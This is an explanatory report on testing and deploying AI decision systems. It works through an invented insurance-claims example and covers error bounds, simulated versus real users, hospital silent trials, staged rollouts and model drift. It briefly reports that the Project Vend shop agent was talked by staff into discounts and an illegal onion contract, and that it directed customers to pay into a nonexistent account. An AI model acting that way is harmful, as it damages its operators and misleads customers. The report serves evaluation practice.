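Suppose a system makes serious errors at a rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent cases all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

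*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 clean cases, the insurer can therefore conclude that the error rate is below about 0.1%. To claim fewer than one serious error in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean cases. That is three days of claims, and checking them by hand at $6 each would cost $180,000. Even then, the live system could make almost one serious error a day.

One serious error among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to make the same claim. It can't fix the fault and carry on counting, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

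The rule also assumes that the checker notices every serious error. If it notices only 90%, the bound after 30,000 clean cases is about one in 9,000. The cases must also be independent and come from the same mix as live claims. Generating 30,000 claims by changing the names and sums in 100 templates mostly tests the same 100 situations repeatedly.

### Success over repeated runs

If a system succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task and each attempt is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is only 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed pass^*k*.

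Assuming that attempts are independent can make estimates of repeated success very wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result for GPT-4o, now an old model, on the shop tasks of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The difference is probably because the model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

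An average of 90% can therefore describe a system that fails at random a tenth of the time on every kind of claim, or one that always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. The second system's pass^8 is also 90%, because its results don't vary between runs, and the insurer can manage it by sending the tenth kind to handlers.

The insurer can find out which it has by running each test claim eight times and sorting the claims into those the system always, sometimes or never gets right, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does with computer tasks. A single run can easily miss the "sometimes" group, because a claim that the system gets right half the time has an even chance of passing one run but only a 0.4% chance of passing all eight. Repeated runs don't increase *n* in the 3/*n* rule, though, because eight runs of one claim are not eight independent cases.

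*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins and reporting each measure separately, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result. One of its measures is how often a control blocks the agent from taking a prohibited action. If the insurer's agent requests a $5,000 payment and the payment service refuses, the attempt should still count against the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also proposes measuring how much the cost varies between runs.

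### Simulated and real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whether simulated customers behave like people. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent, GPT-5.2, served both groups. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

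The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They were more cooperative, gave more information at once and complained less. GPT-4o's messages, for example, differed from people's in these ways:

| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The insurer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from its test results. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial with 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made one simulator more lifelike in some respects but less lifelike overall.

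The automatic scoring was also questionable. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. Customers can misjudge too, since they may not know the company's rules, but a disagreement this large means somebody should read a sample of the conversations.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover all levels of difficulty, to people in four countries. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of the difference between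 the simulated and human results may be due to chance, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each.

The differences between groups are more worrying for an insurer. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulation also predicted real results less accurately for the second group. Testing with a single simulated customer would not have revealed these differences. The agent was GPT-4o, so a current one may do better, but the insurer would have to test it with real people to find out.

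Participants in both studies were playing a role, and customers waiting for their own money may be even less patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It and Anthropic then tried the same kind of business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop there for about a month in 2025 and lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15.

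In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that simulated tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. The customers in the real-world test were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to trick the agent. Simulated customers who rarely push back would not have prepared the agent for this.

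Results improved after Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas, such as an illegal contract for onions. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026.

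Lessons from the real shop also improved the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a revised version with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, in which each model runs the business for five simulated years, one at a time. This is a sensible use of live failures, but the real and simulated shops had different customers and tools, so nobody can calculate from their results how far the simulation overstated the agent's ability.

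### What driverless cars add

Developers of driverless cars have relied on simulation for longer, partly because the 3/*n* rule implies so many miles of road testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 300 million miles without one to show a lower rate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that a software change may require new evidence.

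One review covered 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, 132 of which compared the two directly. An unrealistic simulator can give engineers false confidence if it is too easy, or waste their time if it produces failures that never happen on the road.

*Sim2Val* (2025), by Luo, Yang and colleagues, mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the clearer validations of simulation against real driving. They used a simulator to rebuild 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around curves, with the same driving software. The correlation between road and simulation was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

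They then used extra simulated drives to make the road results more precise. If the scenes driven on the road were easier in simulation than simulated scenes in general, for instance, the method adjusts the road average accordingly. With *n* paired drives, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

times its value from the road drives alone. For distance to other vehicles at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 road drives.

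The same method saved almost nothing for a four-legged robot, because the correlation between its simulated and real errors was only 0.07. A simulator can look convincing but predict poorly, so developers have to measure the correlation for each task. Luo and colleagues studied average performance, and a simulator that predicts the usual distance to other cars may still be wrong about rare crashes.

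Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, measures realism by how closely a truck's path in simulation matches its path on the road. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), by the company's founder, reports a score of 99.7%, calculated as 100 × (1 − the average relative distance between the paths). This is Waabi's own figure, and an average could hide a few large mismatches. *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (Axios, 2026) reports that other companies do not share similar measurements.

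Urtasun's argument for comparing identical scenes also applies to office decisions. A truck might brake hard equally often on the road and in simulation, but for different reasons. Similarly, the insurer's system could refuse 6% of claims in both live use and simulation, but still refuse the wrong ones in simulation.

Comparing overall rates also takes a lot of data. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated tests (2.25%). The true road rate could be from 0.6 percentage points below the simulated rate to 2.9 points above it, so even 500 road tests would not show that the simulator was accurate to within two points.

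### Measuring the simulator and choosing the cases

There is no accepted way to measure how realistic a simulator for office decisions is. Zhou and colleagues propose an index from 0 to 100 for how closely simulated customers match people. It combines how the customers write, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them and how they rate it. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model simulating a customer scored 76.0. But the index doesn't cover the simulator's copies of databases or documents, and Zhou and colleagues say that each new setting needs its own comparison with people.

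The insurer could adapt the method from driving by rebuilding 200 recent claims in its simulator and comparing the agent's actions in each with its actions on the original claim. If the system is not yet live, records from shadow operation could supply the original actions. At an error rate of 1%, 200 claims would contain only about two errors, too few for a useful correlation. Measures of more frequent actions would work better, such as whether the agent searched for earlier claims or how many questions it asked.

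Another weakness is that the same team often builds the system and writes its tests. If nobody on the team thought of a customer claiming twice for one windscreen, the agent will have no instruction to look for it and the tests won't include it. The team may also adjust the prompt until the system passes all 500 test claims, and a perfect score is then weak evidence that it will handle new claims correctly.

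Someone outside the development team should write or select some of the test cases and keep them secret until the final test. Complaints, appeals and audit findings are good sources because they contain mistakes the team did not foresee. Once the developers have seen a secret case, they can add it to the ordinary tests, and the outsider needs to replace it with a new one.

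## Shadow operation and staged rollout

Even secret test cases come from the past, but in shadow operation the AI system receives live cases as they arrive. The organisation stores the system's outputs, and nobody acts on them. The insurer's handlers continue to decide every claim without seeing the system's answers. Once the insurer learns the right decision on a claim, it compares that decision with the system's answer.

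### How shadow operation works

When a claim arrives, software sends it to both a handler and the AI system. The system reads the policy and the photographs over the same connections it will use in live work. Its login is read-only, and its payment requests go to a dummy service, as in simulation.

The software stores the system's decision, confidence and version before the handler decides. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for teams that let AI agents change software projects, also recommends saving each prediction when it is made instead of reconstructing it from logs. It advises recording who or what made every later correction, because some corrections are poor evidence of the right answer. The insurer can probably trust a change to a payment that a handler made after phoning the garage, but someone should check a change that another program made automatically.

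As in a replay, the handlers' decisions are not a reliable standard for judging the system. If handlers get 4% of claims wrong and the system gets 3.5% wrong, they will disagree on at most 750 of the day's 10,000 claims. At $6 a claim, having experienced staff decide those claims afresh would cost up to $4,500 a day, and checking 300 of the claims on which the handlers and the system agreed would add $1,800.

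Shadow operation can also find problems that a replay misses. Last year's files are complete, but the repair bill for a live claim may arrive two days after the photograph. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a shadow run can reveal missing inputs, delays and more alerts than staff can handle. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's records system, adds that a shadow run can expose a badly chosen test set. For example, if the insurer's developers had tested only on claims that closed without an appeal, their results would not hold for live claims, because nobody knows in advance which customers will appeal.

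### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call shadow operation a silent trial and have published some of the most detailed accounts of it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions while doctors, who did not see them, treated the patients as usual.

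The model did no better than guessing. The table gives its AUROC, which here shows how well it separated obstructed kidneys from the others.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 |
| First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Same trial, after adjusting for age and side of the body | 0.51 |
| Same trial, after also converting the image files | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial, with a retrained model | 0.91 |

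At the chosen cut-off, the model classed every kidney in the first trial as obstructed, mainly because the developers had trained it on JPEG files and the clinic's new images were PNG files. The researchers had suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for this hardly helped.

Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial to find the fault, so they needed new patients to test the repair. In the second trial, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but still raised a false alarm for 46% of the others. No patient's treatment depended on the model in either trial.

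*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent silent trial of an agent system built on a language model. The system read doctors' notes to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases, was at least 0.91 on every type of yes-or-no question. During three months of silent operation on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

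Gallifant and colleagues think the drop probably came from newer note templates, a wider range of patients and changes in how doctors write. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, is now old, and a current one might perform better on unfamiliar notes. Model fees for all 884 notes were only about $18.50, so the main way for an organisation to save money on shadow operation is to check fewer answers.

Hospitals also use these trials to prepare for live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British team ran a chest X-ray system in shadow mode before radiologists could see its results. The team used the findings to choose the system's settings and write its safety case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires researchers to compare results across patient groups during the silent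 stage and to document tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before they move on.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Systems that performed well on past data often performed less well in later tests. Few of the studies were silent trials, and their methods varied because there is no standard yet.

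### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why a hospital should test a model on its own patients even if hundreds of other hospitals already use it. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released the first version in 2018. In 2021, an external validation led by Andrew Wong measured an AUROC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its positive results were correct.

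Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The hospitals switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

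False alarms remained common. Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The cut-off ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Local testing also showed how often the model had too little data. In the first hour after a patient arrives, it needs a blood count to give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with 10% at Emory.

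In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What shadow operation cannot show

A silent trial can't measure how AI changes people's work, because they never see its answers. Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and the share of notes on which staff graded all six side effects correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%.

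Staff also agreed with each other much more often when they had the suggestions. That could mean the AI helped them apply the rules consistently, or that they copied the same mistakes from it. The experiment was not designed to tell these explanations apart.

Shadow operation also cannot show how customers will react to the new system, because handlers still decide every claim. Once the system goes live, fraudsters may notice that it pays bills under $500 within seconds and send more bills for $490. An honest customer who receives a quick refusal might appeal, give up or call three times.

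The AI's own actions can also distort the evidence about its accuracy. Suppose the system flags a claim as suspicious, a handler phones the garage, and the customer withdraws the claim. The insurer may then record no fraud, so the flag looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which such feedback made successful models appear to get worse after launch. Retraining the insurer's system on these records could teach it to stop flagging fraud.

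Feedback can also make a model look better. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert might prompt those orders. The overall sepsis rate did not change when the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

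### The live stages

GitHub recommends introducing agents in four steps. At first, the agent only reports what it finds. It then previews the changes it would make. If a preview isn't enough, it makes real changes to a disposable copy. It changes the live system last. GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation", which differs from shadow operation because the agent's actions take effect in the copy.

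For the insurer, the copy would include a payment service and a claims register. It could reveal that two agents working on the same claim at once each create a payment, which neither agent's written recommendation would show. GitHub advises keeping the copy simple and temporary so it does not become a second system to maintain.

The insurer's own plan might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, since no standard sets them.

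| Stage | Enter when | Measures watched | Stop when | Who decides to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice only:** a handler decides and makes the payment | In shadow operation, the system makes no more errors than handlers on any main type of claim | Time per claim and catch rate on planted errors | Catch rate falls below 80% | Head of claims |
| **Action after approval:** the agent prepares the payment and a handler releases it | Catch rate is at least 90%, and payments work correctly in the copy | Wrong sums or accounts, review times | The agent prepares a payment to a wrong account | Heads of claims and payments |
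| **Automatic action on 1% of claims** | The error rate at 97% confidence or above is clearly below 3.3%, and staff have rehearsed the stop switch | Every automatic decision, checked the same day | A sequential test signals a fault, or one serious error occurs | Chief risk officer |
| **Wider shares:** 10%, then up to 75% | The previous share has passed its test, and its slow outcomes have arrived | 300 random claims a day, appeals, refusals by customer group | As at 1%, or a circuit breaker trips | Chief risk officer |

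The last stage ends at 75% because the other claims fall below the 97% confidence threshold and still go to a handler.

Stopping a rollout should be easier than advancing it. Any handler on duty could be allowed to stop automatic decisions, while only the chief risk officer could restart them. The person who decides to advance should not receive a bonus that depends on the savings. When a stage is stopped, claims return to the previous stage, and the insurer separately works out which completed payments need correcting.

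The insurer should select the 1% at random from the claims that the system would be allowed to decide. The remaining eligible claims then form a fair comparison group, so the insurer can see whether automatic handling leads to more appeals or duplicate payments. If random selection is impossible, *DEPLOYR* suggests that comparing cases just above and just below a threshold may be suitable. Claims at 97.1% and 96.9% confidence should be similar in most other ways, but the result applies only to claims near the threshold.

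Some actions should never reach the last stage. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how Dayos, a software company, limits an agent that handles technical support requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit those actions every two weeks. It needs a person's approval for riskier fixes, and it may not change access permissions. The insurer could likewise keep decisions about suspected fraud at the advice stage permanently.

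### A public-sector rollout in Singapore

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated in May 2026, recommends controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can affect. Its main example is GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services.

GovTech introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

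During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a way to reach approved tools from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the new safeguards. It also learned that developers were approving too many commands, so it allowed some commands to run in a sandbox without approval. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the update. In this phase, developers in other agencies get access first, followed by outside contractors. GovTech is adding outside tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

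The case is a good example of waiting until controls are in place before extending access. It is weaker evidence that the rollout was safe, because IMDA does not report error rates, incidents, or any measured result that GovTech had to reach before the second phase.

### What a small share protects against

Suppose a fault makes 5% of the system's decisions wrong and the insurer takes four hours to notice. About 1,667 claims arrive in that time. The table shows how many of them the system would decide if it handled different shares of the claims. It also shows how long the system would take at each share to collect 30,000 cases without a serious error, the number the 3/*n* rule requires to support a serious error rate below one in 10,000.

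| Share of claims | Claims exposed in four hours | Average loss | Chance of at least one wrong decision | Time to collect 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | $170 | 58% | 300 days |
| 10% | 167 | $1,670 | Over 99.9% | 30 days |
| 75% | 1,250 | $12,500 | Over 99.9% | 4 days |
| 100% | 1,667 | $16,700 | Over 99.9% | 3 days |

At a 1% share, the fault causes on average about a hundredth as many wrong decisions as at full share, but there is a 42% chance that it causes none in those four hours. Four hours without a wrong decision is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

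The saving also depends on why the insurer takes four hours to notice a fault. If reviewers need that long to reach a claim, a small share limits the damage in the meantime. But if the insurer notices a fault only after three wrong decisions, it loses about $600 at any share. Three wrong decisions would take 14 hours on average at a 1% share and nine minutes at full share.

Waiting 300 days at 1% is rarely practical. Shadow operation can supply 30,000 cases in three days without affecting customers, although someone still has to check them. The insurer could use the shadow stage to look for rare wrong decisions and the 1% stage to look for problems that appear only when the system acts.

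### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update without a staged rollout, and it crashed Windows computers running the company's software. The update contained rules for detecting attacks rather than an AI model, but an organisation could release a new prompt to all its customers in the same way.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced that February, that had 21 fields when the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as rules accepted anything in the last field, because the software did not read the missing value. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, the software tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

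Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used rules that accepted anything in the last field. A separate validation program approved the new rules because it was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble. Its preliminary review cites those releases, along with trust in the validation program, as part of the basis for the July release, but none of the four rules had used the last field. The insurer would make the same mistake if it treated a year of correct windscreen payments as evidence that the system could read a new kind of policy.

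CrowdStrike concluded that every such update needs a staged rollout. It now tests each one on a small initial group, then releases it to successively larger groups called rings. After each step, it waits and collects data on crashes, false detections and slow performance before continuing the rollout or reversing the update. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the affected type of software was online again.

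A staged rollout is best at catching crashes, because they appear almost immediately and are impossible to overlook. This crash would very probably have shown up in the first ring. A staged rollout is less suited to catching errors such as a duplicate payment, which looks like any other payment and may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

During a rollout, the team looks at new results every day and is tempted to advance to the next stage as soon as they look good. Suppose reviewers check 20 automatic decisions a day and the team advances after the first day without an error. If the system gets 5% of decisions wrong, each day has a 36% chance of showing no errors (0.95²⁰), so the team has an 89% chance of advancing the faulty system within five days.

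Checking the data repeatedly also causes false alarms. If a team runs a standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate ten times as data accumulates, stopping at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks by setting its limits in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a simple one in the 1940s. The insurer chooses an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%. After each checked decision, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result is under the bad rate than under the good one:

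- a wrong decision adds ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61
- a right decision adds ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041

To keep the chance of either mistake at about 5%, the insurer stops the system when the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and lets it advance when the total falls to −2.94.

Dividing everything by 0.041 gives a rule that staff can follow without logarithms. They keep a score that starts at zero, adding 39 for each wrong decision and subtracting 1 for each right one. They stop the system if the score reaches 72 and advance it if the score reaches −72. If the first 72 decisions are all right, the system can advance. Two wrong decisions among the first eight stop it. With one early mistake, it needs 111 right decisions to advance.

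A system with a 1% error rate would need about 110 checked decisions on average, or roughly a day at a 1% share. Staff can look at the total after every claim without increasing the risk of a mistake. But a system with a 3% error rate could pass or fail, so passing rules out a serious fault but doesn't prove that the rate is below the insurer's 3.3% limit. Like the 3/*n* rule, the test assumes that reviewers notice every error and that errors occur independently, so a misread clause that affects a batch of similar claims could make the result misleading.

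### Slow outcomes and fast expansion

A sequential test can count only errors that someone has already found. The auditor found the duplicate windscreen payment seven weeks after the insurer made it.

Suppose the insurer starts at a 1% share and doubles it every week. By the end of the seventh week, the share is 64% and the system has decided 88,900 claims. If it makes two duplicate payments per 10,000 claims, it has made about 18. The audit of the first week's 700 claims has only just finished, and there is a 13% chance that they include a duplicate, so the insurer would probably move to its full 75% share without having detected the problem.

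The insurer could instead limit the number of automatic decisions whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. With a seven-week delay, a constant 1% share produces 4,900 such decisions and a 10% share produces 49,000. If the insurer will tolerate only 10,000, it can't go much above 2% until it finds a faster way to detect duplicates.

An early warning sign can shorten the wait. For example, the log shows within seconds whether the agent skipped the search for earlier claims, and the insurer could stop the rollout if even one automatic payment lacks that search. But a warning sign helps only with the problem it predicts. The agent might always run the search and still misread the result, so some slow audits remain necessary, like the two-year follow-up in the MASAI mammography trial.

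### Criteria for advancing

Published rollout plans describe the order of the stages in more detail than the conditions for moving between them. GitHub asks whether a team trusts the workflow enough to let it act on the live system, but gives no error rate or number of cases. IMDA's account of GovTech has no numerical conditions either. CrowdStrike publishes what it monitors in each ring, but not how long it waits or which results would stop an update.

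Without such conditions, a team can easily advance after a set time, such as two weeks. At a 1% share, two weeks produce 1,400 decisions. Even if none contains a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be about one in 470. Those two weeks may also not have included a hailstorm or a rush of claims after a holiday. A minimum period is still useful because some problems occur only at the end of a month, but the insurer should combine it with a minimum number of checked cases.

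Starting with easy cases limits harm, and GovTech had good reason to begin with less sensitive systems, but the results do not carry over to harder cases. On the invented day, the error rate was 0.5% for claims at 99% confidence or above and 2% for claims between 97% and 99%. If the insurer began with only the first group, its error rate on newly automated claims would quadruple when it added the second, even though the system had not changed.

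The insurer could keep the early stages safe by starting with claims for small amounts, but it should choose among them at random so that the sample includes claims with blurred photographs and translated bills. Each new type of claim needs its own rollout. A system that has paid windscreen claims correctly for a year should still begin injury claims in shadow operation.

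## Drift, model updates and rollback

The evidence from the insurer's rollout goes out of date even if the insurer never adds a new type of claim, because customers send in different claims, handlers and garages change their habits, and the provider replaces the model. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) note in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that shifts in patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions gradually make an unchanged medical model less accurate.

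### Changes the log shows and changes it hides

The insurer can use its log to detect drift in incoming cases the same day, but it needs outside information to notice that the right answers to familiar-looking cases have changed.

| What changes | Example | Visible without knowing the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers send translated bills | Yes |
| Outputs | Refusals fall by a third | Yes, but not whether the decisions are better |
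| Right answers for the same inputs | A garage fits used windscreens and bills them as new | No |
| Handlers' habits | Handlers stop opening the photographs | Partly: the log shows the files opened, but measuring the catch rate takes planted errors |

The used windscreens are especially hard to detect. The bills and photographs look the same as before, so the system's confidence does not fall, and a reviewer who reads the same file will also approve the payment. To find them, the insurer would have to inspect some of the repaired cars.

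Reviewers can detect other changes, such as a court ruling on what a policy covers, if they know about them. But if the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the 300 random checks a day would find about six errors instead of three, and it could take a week to be sure the increase was not chance.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly measure changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). It compares each group's share of cases now with its share in an earlier period:

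PSI = Σ (*new share* − *old share*) × ln(*new share* / *old share*).

On the invented day, 20% of the claims with 97–99% confidence came with translated documents. Suppose that share rises to 30%.

| Documents | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not translated | 80% | 70% | −0.10 × ln(0.70 / 0.80) = 0.013 |
| Translated | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
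| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.054 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary limits, under which an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2. The insurer's index of 0.054 would not trigger an alert under either rule, although the translated group has grown by half. The system gets 6% of translated claims wrong and 1% of the others, so if the insurer still automates both, daily errors in this confidence group rise from 50 to about 62. The additional errors cost $2,500 a day.

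Fixed limits also ignore the number of cases. With 100 claims in ten equal groups, the index would exceed 0.1 roughly a third of the time even if nothing had changed. With 2,500 claims in two groups, it would exceed 0.0015 by chance on only about one day in 20, so 0.054 is clearly a real change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, which let an organisation run a statistical test for drift. However, a test on a large sample will also detect trivial changes. The insurer would do better to base its alarm on the cost of the extra errors, which requires knowing the error rate in each group.

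The index also becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two periods, for example when the first claim arrives for a new make of car. Analysts can avoid this by merging small groups.

### Retirement dates and late migrations

A provider can change the model more abruptly than customers' claims change. The insurer's first protection is to pin the version by requesting a specific dated model instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model.

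A pinned model version still expires when the provider retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI may also retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch but reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency.

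Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In 2024, it promised at least six months for most models, but its *Model deprecations* now sets the minimum at 60 days. On 23 November 2026, for example, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that date, requests to the model on Anthropic's own service will fail.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined changes to open-source projects on GitHub that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of migrations away from a retired model came after the provider had shut it down. Not all of these late migrations fixed a broken application, because some applications were no longer in use and some developers were only tidying old code. Among the late migrations that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to a live application.

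Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% from a service for which OpenAI gave a year's notice. Those OpenAI migrations also required developers to rewrite their code, which may have encouraged them to plan. Companies with dedicated staff may do better than the volunteers behind many open-source projects.

In 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If the insurer's software treated a failed request as a refusal, it would reject every claim from the moment the model was retired. The software should send claims whose requests fail to handlers and raise an alarm.

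### Rerunning the tests case by case

A newer model can score better on average and still fail cases that the old one handled well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

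| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
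| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so fewer cases would probably change on simple windscreen claims.

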